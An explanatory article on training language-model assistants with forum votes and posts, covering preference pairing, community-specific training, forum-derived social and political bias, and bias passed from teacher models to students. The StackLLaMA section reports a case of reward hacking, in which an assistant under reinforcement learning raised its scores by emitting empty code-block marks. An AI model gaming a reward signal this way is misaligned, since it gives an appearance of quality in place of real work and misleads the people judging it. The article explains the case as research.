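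Suppose a question receives four comments, at 10:00, 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, with scores of 40, 55, 30 and 1. A developer who looked only at scores would use all six possible pairs. Stanford's rule keeps only one, in which the 11:00 comment is preferred to the 10:00 comment. The 12:00 comment scored lower than both earlier ones, but it had less time to collect votes, so its score is weak evidence that it is less helpful. The dataset excludes the 13:00 comment because it requires a score of at least 2, and that comment has only the one point that every Reddit comment starts with.

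Even the surviving pair is a weak signal, because 55 is only about 1.4 times 40. The researchers suggest that developers may want to use only pairs with a larger ratio, such as 2 or more. In their test on r/askculinary, a model trained on such pairs, with at most five from each post, was more accurate on most of the test data than a model trained on everything. With a minimum ratio of 2, the four comments would yield no training pairs, although the one from 12:00 might have been the best.

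Stanford researchers fine-tuned FLAN-T5-xl, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two Reddit comments had scored higher. The model was right 72–73% of the time overall and between 65% and 80% on individual subreddits. OpenAI's preference models had predicted the choices of InstructGPT's contractors about equally well. But OpenAI told its contractors to judge answers by set criteria, while Reddit's readers could vote for any reason, so accuracy in predicting their votes doesn't show that the higher-scoring comments helped anyone.

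The models also transferred poorly between unrelated subreddits, such as from r/askculinary to r/askcarguys. This may be because the communities reward different things, but it could also be because a model needs some knowledge of cars to recognize good advice about brakes. Stanford NLP's larger dataset, *SHP-2*, later added votes from Stack Exchange and has more than a million examples.

### What else earns an upvote

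The rule about timing can't correct for the influence of the score. Reddit shows readers how many points a comment has, and Muchnik and colleagues found in a 2013 randomized experiment that a high score makes further upvotes more likely. The randomization matters because it separates the effect of the score from the quality of the comment, since good comments would keep attracting votes even if nobody could see the score.

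Suppose two comments are equally good, but a friend of the later comment's author upvotes it early. Suppose also that 10% of the next 500 readers upvote the comment that is ahead and 8% upvote the other. The later comment would finish about 10 points ahead, so the pair would pass Stanford's test. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that models trained on their data may not predict what people would choose if they voted independently.

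Voters also reward entertainment, which is why LIMA's developers chose Reddit posts by hand. Stanford's researchers tried to avoid the problem by choosing subreddits where people value helpful answers, but some odd comments remained. In one example from r/askculinary, someone has been using tweezers to take raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds, and has 10 pounds left. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down cell walls. The other says that raspberry stains on a dress will fade within weeks, which doesn't answer the question. That comment still had at least one upvote, because the dataset excludes comments without any.

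Agreement is harder to separate from helpfulness. The subreddit r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, supplies 41,646 of the pairs, more than the medical, veterinary and legal subreddits combined. A reader there may upvote a comment because it is well argued or because they already agreed with its conclusion. The dataset records the votes but not the reasons for them, so a preference model could learn to favor popular opinions.

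The researchers also point out that the winning comment is not always the more accurate one. They say comments usually lack sources, except in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations. That subreddit supplies less than 1% of the pairs.

### StackLLaMA and the reward for code

A preference model can also learn a superficial sign of a good answer. This happened with StackLLaMA, an assistant that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built from Stack Exchange data in 2023. In Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the procedure has three stages:

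1. The developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on some of Stack Exchange's questions and answers.
2. They trained a preference model on 100,000 pairs of answers and kept another 50,000 for testing.
3. The assistant wrote new answers, the preference model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant so that it would earn higher scores.

The developers took at most ten pairs from each question so that questions with dozens of answers would not dominate. They applied the same limit in Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset with more than ten million pairs.

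In some training runs, the assistant's scores suddenly rose while its answers became little more than repeated copies of the marks that open a code block. *StackLlama*, the developers' guide to the project, explains that the preference model had learned to reward those marks because answers with code usually ranked higher on Stack Exchange. The problem was fairly rare, and to limit it the developers subtracted a penalty from the score when the assistant's output moved too far from that of the model they had started with.

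Even accurate votes can train a preference model to reward the wrong thing. On a programming site, an answer with code often is more helpful than one without it, so the voters weren't necessarily mistaken. But the preference model could achieve a low loss by detecting code, without assessing whether it worked. Reinforcement learning then pushed the assistant to produce the marks that indicate code without the code itself.

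### Stack Exchange compared with Reddit and Quora

Newer research suggests that some forums' votes are much more useful than others'. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three preference models from Qwen2.5-7B, each on 800,000 pairs of answers from a different site. The answers in each pair had different net votes. The team then tested the models on other people's comparisons. The table shows how often each model picked the right answer, where guessing would give 50%.

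| Source of votes | Chatbot users' choices | Correct answers over incorrect ones | RewardBench, a mixed set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Reddit's votes were only slightly better than guessing at predicting which answer a chatbot user would prefer. The team doesn't mention correcting for timing in its description of the pairing method, so the advantage early comments have in collecting votes may explain part of this. Stack Exchange's votes did better on every test. Their accuracy of 62.8% was higher than the 60.2% that ArmoRM, an existing open preference model, scored on the same choices, though it still seems low.

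Models trained on votes for mathematical answers did about as well as models trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange, even on ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues concluded that preferences transfer between subjects, which seems to contradict Stanford's results for cooking and cars. One possible reason is that Stack Exchange's sites share similar rules and habits, while each subreddit has its own. The tests also differed, since Stanford's models had to predict another community's votes and Wang's had to choose between answers in general benchmarks.

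The size of the lead in votes mattered less than Stanford's advice would suggest. Wang's team trained separate models on Stack Exchange pairs with small and large vote differences. Models trained on pairs that differed by only one or two votes predicted chatbot users' choices 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for pairs that differed by at least 11. On RewardBench, training on the smallest differences gave a lower score, 79.9% compared with 85.2%. These results don't directly contradict Stanford's, because Stanford compared scores by ratio and Wang's team compared them by difference. A comment with a score of 3 has three times the score of a comment with 1, but leads it by only two votes.

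Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes. As the number of pairs grew, models of every size became better at spotting answers with planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point. The largest model also improved steadily at choosing correct answers in mathematics, programming and science. But training on more pairs did not make the models better at predicting which open-ended answers people or GPT-4 would prefer.

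Stack Exchange votes therefore seem to be a better guide to correctness than to popularity with chatbot users. In one of the team's examples, users preferred a false proof to a valid counterexample in answer to a question about divisibility. The model trained on votes scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which corresponds to a 93% probability that the counterexample is the better answer. Voters can still miss faults that don't stop a solution from working, as they did with the insecure Java code on Stack Overflow.

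Length was another influence. Early in training, the preference model correctly predicted voters' choices about 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Longer answers tended to get more votes, perhaps because their writers had made more effort, but the model favored length more than voters did. With more data, it became better at recognizing good short answers. Wang and colleagues thought this improvement might explain why the model's preferences stopped matching those of chatbot users, who often like length and formatting. Correcting for those features removed only part of the mismatch.

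Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs where an existing preference model disagreed with the voters. Quora's score on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, while Stack Exchange's rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%, probably because its moderation had already removed many poor answers. They nevertheless argued against such filtering because it replaces voters' preferences with those of the existing model. Models trained only on the rejected pairs chose the correct answer about 35% of the time. Wang and colleagues interpreted the rejected votes as genuine preferences that conflicted with the others, which is generous when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

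Like Askell's team, they found that votes were most useful for training a model before fine-tuning it on human comparisons. When they fine-tuned the largest model on about 7,000 expert comparisons, its accuracy in choosing correct mathematical answers was 69.9% without earlier training on votes and 77.2% with it. With about 800,000 comparisons, the figures were 79.4% and 83.0%. Training on votes didn't consistently improve the largest model's safety results, which is unsurprising, since people rarely ask Stack Exchange for something an assistant should refuse.

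### Training on one community's votes

If communities want different things, a developer could train a separate model for each. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) did this for r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated subreddit where people in distress receive support. They wanted a small model that could help volunteers write replies without sending private messages to a commercial company.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 42,503 comments with a score of at least 2. They then trained it on 4,390 pairs of better and worse replies using direct preference optimization, which adjusts the assistant directly, without a separate preference model. Some pairs consisted of a comment with a very high score and one with a very low score. In others, the better reply was a popular human comment and the worse one came from the fine-tuned model.

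Crowd workers then rated replies from Reddit, from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and from the trained model. Higher numbers are better:

| Quality | Reddit comment | GPT-5-nano | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Practical advice | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

The trained model scored far above the kind of comment it had learned from. This casts doubt on the training method's assumption that popular human comments are better than a model's replies. The result also doesn't show how much the votes contributed, because Mistral-7B-Instruct was already a chat assistant and the crowd workers didn't rate its original replies. Kim and colleagues later trained the model on 675 more pairs based on the crowd workers' ratings, which brought its average score within about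 1% of GPT-5-nano's. Members of r/SuicideWatch might have judged the replies differently, since many go there to hear from people with similar experiences.

In its *Dataset Card for "compred"*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organization, makes a broader case for separating communities. It objects that the usual training methods assume an average user and combine contradictory preferences into one preference model. For example, Stanford's dataset includes r/AskHistorians, whose readers expect a detailed answer with sources, and r/explainlikeimfive, whose readers want a simple explanation. A single preference model has to compromise between them or learn from the question which kind of answer to favor.

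Training a separate model for each community would leave some communities with very little data. Stanford's dataset has 62,888 pairs from r/askengineers but only 3,041 from r/asksocialscience. A developer would also have to decide which community's preferences to apply to each user. Someone who asks why the Roman Republic fell might want the historians' answer or the simple one, and the question alone doesn't show which.

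## Whose views and prejudices forum posts carry into a model

The people who write and vote on a forum are not a cross-section of the public, which is the usual reason for expecting an assistant trained on their posts to be biased. But an assistant can be biased in several ways, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. Four kinds of bias are relevant to forum data:

- Participation bias concerns who writes and votes. In a 2022 survey by Stack Overflow, 92% of respondents were men.
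- Portrayal bias concerns what posts say about groups of people. When researchers trained a model on r/wallstreetbets, a subreddit about stock trading, and asked for its opinion on women, one reply insulted their intelligence.
- Opinion bias concerns which views prevail. Users of r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit that Reddit has since banned, mainly discussed resistance to COVID-19 restrictions, so a model trained on it would see few arguments for wearing a mask.
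- Coverage bias concerns which topics and languages appear. A model trained on English-language questions from Quora gets no practice in helping a Kenyan farmer who asks in Swahili about a land dispute.

Unbalanced authorship and prejudiced content can occur separately. Men probably wrote most of Stack Overflow's answers about sorting a list, but those answers rarely describe people. A forum with equal numbers of men and women could still be full of contempt for foreigners.

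### Who uses Reddit and Stack Overflow

The best recent figures on Reddit come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), for which 5,511 US adults answered questions online, by mail or by phone. A quarter of them said they used Reddit. The share was 26% a year earlier and 18% in 2021, according to Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*. The 2026 results from Pew Research Center show large differences between groups:

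| | Group with higher use | Group with lower use |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | College graduates: 36% | High school or less: 12% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 36% | Under $30,000: 16% |
| Party | Democrats and leaners: 32% | Republicans and leaners: 20% |
| Area | Suburban: 29% | Rural: 16% |
| Gender | Men: 27% | Women: 23% |

If the two parties had equal numbers of supporters, these figures would mean that Democrats make up about 62% of the two parties' supporters on Reddit. The same calculation for gender gives about 54% men, so Reddit is much less male than Stack Overflow appears to be.

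These figures count anyone who ever uses Reddit, including people who only read it. An assistant learns from the people who post, who may be quite different from Reddit's users as a whole. Estimates also vary with the survey method. In Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit*, a survey from the summer of 2025, 45% of adults said they used the site. Verasight recruited part of its panel online, which probably brought in more heavy internet users, while nearly half of Pew's respondents that year filled in a paper questionnaire. Pew's estimate is therefore more credible, but neither survey covers Reddit's users outside the United States.

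In Stack Overflow's 2022 survey of programmers, 5.2% of the 70,853 people who answered the question about gender were women and 1.7% were non-binary or gender non-conforming. Women made up 8.0% of those still learning to code. About 63% of respondents were between 18 and 34, and fewer than 4% were 55 or older.

The survey also suggests coverage bias. China supplied 632 respondents and Belgium 626, although China has more than a hundred times as many people. Many Chinese programmers presumably ask their questions elsewhere, on sites such as SegmentFault. A model trained only on Stack Overflow would therefore miss much of what they discuss, including problems with software little used outside China.

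The respondents chose to take part, so the survey may not reflect the people who write the site's answers. Stack Overflow acknowledged that it had work to do to make the survey representative. The site's audience may also have changed since 2022. The Stack Overflow (2026) survey received 30,903 responses, fewer than half as many as in 2022.

Unequal participation also affects whose answers earn points. In a 2019 study of Stack Overflow, May, Wachs and Hannák found that the average woman had about half the reputation points of the average man. Men posted more answers and earned more points per answer, while women asked more questions and earned more points per question. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, the 2026 study in which judges saw only the text of the answers, attributed the reputation gap mainly to how much people posted and found no substantial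 gender bias in the choice of best answers. Under either explanation, a developer who collects the site's top answers will get relatively few by women, even if voters treat every answer fairly.

Neither these surveys nor the fine-tuning experiments described below cover Quora. Figures from Reddit are not a safe substitute, since the two sites may attract different people.

### Training a model on one community at a time

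Surveys show who uses a forum but not what a model learns from their posts. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning six copies of GPT-Neo, a pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on a different collection of 1.5 to 2.8 million post-comment pairs. The training resembled supervised fine-tuning on forum answers, except that they did not select the pairs for quality.

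Four of the collections came from Reddit. They contained two months of r/wallstreetbets, a month of several cryptocurrency subreddits, everything from r/NoNewNormal, and posts from across Reddit that mentioned COVID-19. The other two came from the Muslim forum Ummah and the Christian forum ChristianChat.

The researchers wrote six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?", and filled the gap with words for 15 groups defined by gender, race, sexual orientation, religion or wealth. This gave 266 prompts. The six fine-tuned models and the original GPT-Neo each answered every prompt 50 times, producing 93,100 replies. VADER, a program that measures emotional tone, scored each reply from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and a toxicity classifier called Detoxify scored it for abuse. The average sentiment for a group $d$ was

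$$\bar{S}(d) = \frac{1}{NX}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{x=1}^{X} s\left(g_{x,n}^{(d)}\right)$$

where $X$ is the number of prompts about the group, $N$ is 50, $g_{x,n}^{(d)}$ is the $n$-th reply to prompt $x$, and $s$ is its VADER score. Wald and Pfahler called a model biased if this average differed between comparable groups.

Subtracting one group's average from another's shows how unequally a model portrays them. In this table, which uses the published averages, a positive number means that replies about the first group were more positive:

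| Training text | Christian minus Muslim | White minus Black | Heterosexual minus homosexual | Rich minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.420 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 0.038 | −0.013 | −0.009 | 0.086 |
| r/wallstreetbets | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.265 |
| r/NoNewNormal | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.174 |
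| Ummah | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.115 |
| ChristianChat | 0.236 | −0.001 | 0.058 | 0.129 |

Some communities clearly influenced the models trained on their posts. After training on ChristianChat, the gap in how positively the model's output described Christians and Muslims nearly doubled. After training on r/NoNewNormal, the gap between Christians and Jewish people rose from 0.064 to 0.147. Wald and Pfahler speculated that people who deny the pandemic may also believe antisemitic conspiracy theories. The Ummah model's output was roughly equally positive about all three religions.

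But nearly all the other gaps in the table shrank after fine-tuning. Forum posts often made the replies more hostile without widening the gaps between groups. The r/wallstreetbets model wrote 18 of the 20 most toxic replies in the experiment, yet its average sentiment was close to zero for most groups. A developer would rank it the most biased model by toxicity alone, but the fairest by the gap between Christians and Muslims alone.

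The smaller gaps may not mean that fine-tuning reduced prejudice. Nearly every reply from the r/wallstreetbets model contained abuse or dealt with banning someone from Reddit, and a model that changes the subject regardless of the prompt will treat all groups alike.

Some of the reported biases are also tiny. Wald and Pfahler described the r/NoNewNormal model as the only one with an anti-Asian bias, but its average for Asian people was 0.007 below its average for White people. They count any difference as bias, so chance alone could make a model look biased.

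### What sentiment and toxicity scores miss

Wald and Pfahler warned that the classifiers could have produced some of their results. Many classifiers, including the two they used, give the word "poor" a negative sentiment score and "rich" a positive one. Replies often repeat the words of the prompt, so a model can seem to dislike poor people just by mentioning them. This may explain why every model, including the original, had a gap between its scores for rich and poor people.

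The toxicity scores have the same problem. Replies about homosexual people had the highest average toxicity in every model, but the classifier treats the word "gay" as severely toxic. Wald and Pfahler cite earlier research which found that such classifiers also tend to flag language used mainly by marginalized communities, including African American English. Harmless posts by gay or Black users could therefore look like evidence of prejudice against them.

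The classifiers also make the opposite mistake of scoring prejudiced text too favorably. The r/wallstreetbets reply that insulted women's intelligence received a sentiment score of 0.649, which is strongly positive. The original GPT-Neo suggested that asexual people might have a physical or mental flaw that kept them from earning money, and Detoxify gave this a toxicity score of only 0.250. Prejudice is especially hard to detect this way when the language is polite, as an assistant's usually is.

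Replacing every group's name in the replies with the same neutral word before scoring them would test whether the names themselves cause the gap between rich and poor. If they do, the gap should disappear. People would still need to read a sample, because the classifier may fail to detect stereotypes with or without the names.

### RedditBias

Another way to measure portrayal bias is to ask which statements a model finds more predictable. Barikeri and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, collected real Reddit comments that linked a group to a stereotype and had people label them. The comments concerned religion, race, gender and sexual orientation. The researchers then compared how readily a model would produce a stereotypical statement and its reverse, using a measure called perplexity:

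$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the statement, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means the statement is more predictable to the model. If a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to every token in an insult about Muslims, the perplexity is 20. If it assigns 0.04 to every token in the same insult about Christians, the perplexity is 25, so the insult about Muslims has the higher probability per token. This method doesn't need a sentiment classifier, but how common each group's name is in the pretraining text can also affect the result.

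In tests summarized by Wald and Pfahler, DialoGPT, Microsoft's Reddit-trained model, favored stereotypes about religion but leaned against those about race and sexual orientation. This is evidence against the assumption that a model simply absorbs all of Reddit's prejudices. Microsoft's filtering may partly explain the results, but the test couldn't separate its effect from that of the remaining posts or the original GPT-2 model.

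### Delphi and the source of moral judgments

A model can also learn about situations described on Reddit without learning what Reddit's users thought of them. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, judged whether actions were morally acceptable. Its training data contained about 1.7 million moral judgments. Many were about situations from forums such as r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, but crowd workers made most of the judgments.

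The prejudiced answers that users found in Delphi could have come from the crowd workers or the web text used in pretraining, so it was wrong to assume that Delphi was repeating the verdicts of Reddit's voters. Reddit did influence which dilemmas Delphi learned about, an example of coverage bias. If Reddit users often post about weddings and roommates but rarely about caste or land inheritance, the model gets more practice with weddings and roommates, whoever supplies the judgments.

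### Political leanings and their effects

Biased opinions may matter even when an assistant isn't discussing politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained models on news and Reddit text with different political leanings, then tested them on detecting hate speech and misinformation. The models' political leanings affected how they classified hate speech against different groups and misinformation from different sources. A moderation tool built on such a model could remove an insult to one group and leave up a similar insult to another.

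Feng and colleagues stressed that even a slight imbalance of opinions in non-toxic text can cause this kind of unfairness. A developer could delete every slur from a forum and still train a model with a political leaning. Removing the opinions as well might reduce the leaning, but Feng and colleagues warned that it risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation.

The most detailed recent measurement of political content covers whole training sets, not just forum posts. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled English documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where neutral included anything non-political.

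| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The fine-tuning data contained less political material than the pretraining data, but its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was much higher. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher still. A left-right scale also hides differences in subject. For example, left-leaning documents focused more on minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focused more on taxation and gun laws.

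The team also measured opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, the stance of a training set was

$$S_{\text{pol}} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support the policy and $O$ is the number that oppose it. Thirty supporting documents and ten opposing ones would give a stance of 0.5. To measure the models' own stances, the team used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. It varied the wording of the statements and instructions and repeated every version 30 times, so each model had 2,160 chances to agree or disagree with each statement.

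The models' stances correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, the correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. Ceron and colleagues report this as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change a model's opinions by a corresponding amount.

There is a further reason for caution. The pretraining sets had very similar stances, correlating with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with one set, and that set correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model must correlate with the second set at no less than

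$$0.88 \times 0.96 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.88^2)(1 - 0.96^2)} \approx 0.71$$

even if it never trained on it. A high correlation therefore can't identify which text gave the model its opinions. With only eight policy issues, each correlation is also uncertain. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

The study doesn't report how much of the imbalance came from forums. Reddit's users lean Democratic, according to Pew's figures, but that isn't enough to attribute the political content of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data to them, because teacher models have political leanings too.

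### From biased posts to a biased assistant

Forum posts pass a bias on to an assistant only if the posts contain it, the model learns it in fine-tuning, and it survives any later training. Wald and Pfahler's experiment is evidence that models learn some biases in fine-tuning. Their models differed only in the fine-tuning data, so the differences between them must have come largely from the forums. But Wald and Pfahler tested the models immediately after fine-tuning, without the preference and safety training that a commercial assistant usually receives.

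The original GPT-Neo is an essential control because it shows which biases existed before fine-tuning on posts from the six communities. Its gap between rich and poor was 0.420, compared with 0.129 after fine-tuning on ChristianChat. Without the control, the remaining gap might seem to come from the forum. Leaving forum posts out of fine-tuning wouldn't have produced an unbiased model.

A second control is a copy of the model fine-tuned on different text, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers regardless of the text's content. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. ChristianChat reduced the gap between rich and poor relative to the original model, but the cryptocurrency posts reduced it further, to 0.086, so ChristianChat looks worse when compared with them.

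Ceron and colleagues could follow OLMo 3 through later training because its developers had released intermediate versions. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant on all eight issues, and neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training reversed any of these leanings. The supervised fine-tuning data expressed significantly stronger stances than the pretraining data on five issues. Political opinions can evidently survive both stages, but the study had no comparison model with politically balanced fine-tuning data.

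Evidence conflicts on whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more for a model's biases. Wald and Pfahler cite research from 2021 and 2022 in which fine-tuning data influenced harmful behavior more than pretraining data did, and even small, carefully chosen sets could reduce existing biases. This is a reason to take bias in forum answers seriously. But InstructGPT's training on demonstrations and rankings didn't significantly improve its results on two tests of social bias, and LIMA's answers still included claims of personal experience after training on a thousand examples chosen partly to avoid them. Later training may remove only some biases.

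A more convincing experiment would start with several copies of the same base model. One would train on forum answers, and another on answers that hired writers gave to the same questions, with the number and length of the answers kept equal. Both would then go through identical preference and safety training. If $G$ is the gap between how a model portrays two groups, the share of the forum's effect that survives is

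$$\frac{G_{\text{forum, after}} - G_{\text{control, after}}}{G_{\text{forum, before}} - G_{\text{control, before}}}$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the later training. Suppose the gaps are 0.24 for the forum model and 0.04 for the control at first, and later training reduces them to 0.08 and 0.03. The forum's effect falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so a quarter of it survives. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times to be sure that a difference this small wasn't due to chance, and they would need separate tests for opinions and coverage.

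Researchers could train a third copy of the model on the forum's answers after an editor had removed all explicit or implied claims about social groups. If that copy were as biased as the one trained on the unedited answers, the bias would have to come from something else, such as the choice of subjects or what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Whether forums hold a wider range of views

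The main argument for forums is that their users have a wider range of experience than any small group of writers. InstructGPT's developers hired about 40 contractors, while a quarter of American adults use Reddit. Even the 6% of Americans aged 65 and over who use it number more than three million, far more than any developer could hire. The public can also read a forum's debates, while a company's instructions to its writers are often secret.

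Wald and Pfahler's models give this argument some support. The models trained on the Muslim and Christian forums differed noticeably in their attitudes to religion, and a developer could include both forums in the training data. A small team might have no devout Muslims or Christians, and might not notice that its answers about prayer or fasting sounded like an outsider's.

Including more people doesn't reliably reduce prejudice. The two COVID-19 collections offer a rough test, since one came from a single subreddit and the other from all over Reddit. The broader collection had a much smaller gap between Christians and Muslims (0.025 compared with 0.137), but larger gaps between Asian and Black people (0.116 compared with 0.060) and between rich and poor.

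A wide range of views in the training data also doesn't guarantee a wide range in the answers. Suppose 70% of the posts on a question favor one opinion and 30% favor another. A model that learned these proportions exactly and chose its answers at random in those proportions would give the minority view about 30% of the time. If the developer set it to always choose the most likely answer, the minority view would never appear. Selecting posts by upvotes can also remove the minority view before training starts.

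A small team with good instructions may produce answers with more varied opinions than a large forum does. Open Assistant's guidelines, for instance, required volunteers to present at least two viewpoints, whereas a forum user usually argues for one side.

Instructions help less when the writers lack the relevant experience. A team of people in their twenties can describe both sides of a debate about pensions without knowing what living on a pension is like. Some of Reddit's older users do know, but their posts rarely give their age, so a developer would have trouble finding them and might find it easier to hire a few retired people.

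## Faults that pass from a teacher model to its student

A developer worried about the prejudices of forum users could have a language model write the answers instead. Such answers are polite, rarely contain slurs and look much cleaner than posts from r/wallstreetbets, but they carry traces of both stages of the teacher model's training. The teacher first learned to write from an enormous quantity of web text, including forum posts, and its developer then adjusted it with demonstrations, rankings and safety training. A teacher may have learned from the web to expect a nurse to be a woman, and from its developer to hedge every medical answer, and a student can pick up both habits from the same conversation.

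Generating more conversations doesn't fix this, because a larger training set also repeats the teacher's consistent mistakes more often. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a statistical study of teachers and students, notes that a student can keep these errors even with abundant data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models usually exaggerate the biases of the people whose text they learned from. Models also add new biases, such as a preference for model-written text. If a developer uses a model to choose the best training examples, that preference could favor machine-generated conversations over equally good forum posts.

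### Biased biographies

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as the share of synthetic text in a training set grows. For their experiments on gender, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,600 short biographies of people in six professions, including nurses, architects and software engineers. The same model had written 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the biographies. Some prompts for the synthetic biographies specified a gender or a name, or asked for the life of the more outstanding of two colleagues. A neutral prompt specified only the profession.

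The fine-tuned models then had to identify the professions in real biographies, recommend salaries and choose whom to hire from eight names. Adding synthetic text to the training set made them better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. They recommended higher salaries for everyone, but usually raised men's by more. In hiring, they chose Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often.

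The neutral prompt led to the largest disparities in hiring, even though it had led Llama to write more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions. A developer who checked only the number of women in the data would have expected the opposite problem, if any.

The direction of the bias depended on the model. When the team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and 89,600 biographies, half of them replaced with synthetic ones, the recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. Four Qwen3 models favored men, and a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 favored women. Li and colleagues suggested that fairness training had made GPT-4o-mini sensitive to gender, and that the biographies it generated then reinforced this sensitivity. If so, a student can inherit the effects of a developer's fairness training as well as the biases that training was meant to remove.

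In separate experiments on culture, making 10% or 20% of the training data synthetic generally helped models detect hate speech, spam and offensive language. But even small shares of synthetic data made them worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, tasks that depend directly on recognizing prejudice.

These experiments are only a partial test of pseudo-data, because the models mostly trained on their own output and most of the prompts were designed to introduce bias. The synthetic biographies also differed from the real ones in style, which could explain some of the changes.

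Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, followed the effect over five rounds. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then received the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest, which gave the training set for the next round. To test for bias, the researchers had the model choose between two related professions for each of a separate set of real biographies. The gap for profession $c$ was

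$$EO_c = \text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}$$

where TPR is the share of biographies for which the model chose the correct profession. If it recognized 90% of male professors and 80% of female ones, the gap would be 10 percentage points. The overall score in the next table averages the squares of these gaps, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. One version of the experiment kept training the same model, and the other trained a fresh copy in each round.

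| Round | Gender gap, same model | MMLU, same model | Gender gap, fresh copy | MMLU, fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 17.4 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 14.2 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 17.9 | 39.1 |

After one round, the gap had grown but general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, had barely changed, so bias can increase before other damage becomes obvious. The fresh copies also became more biased, which suggests that the data caused the increase rather than the repeated training. By the fifth round, though, the model that kept training had lost ten points on MMLU, which a developer would have noticed.

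Proskurina and colleagues also stress that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 as the bias grew, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's output is easy for a similar model to predict. Training on human biographies, before any synthetic text, had also raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first synthetic round added for the model that kept training. The results come from one very small model and one kind of text, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in a commercial assistant.

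### How rare answers disappear

Repeated training on machine-written text can also make answers less varied. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes model collapse as a process in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and reflects the original data less accurately. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output may become nearly uniform.

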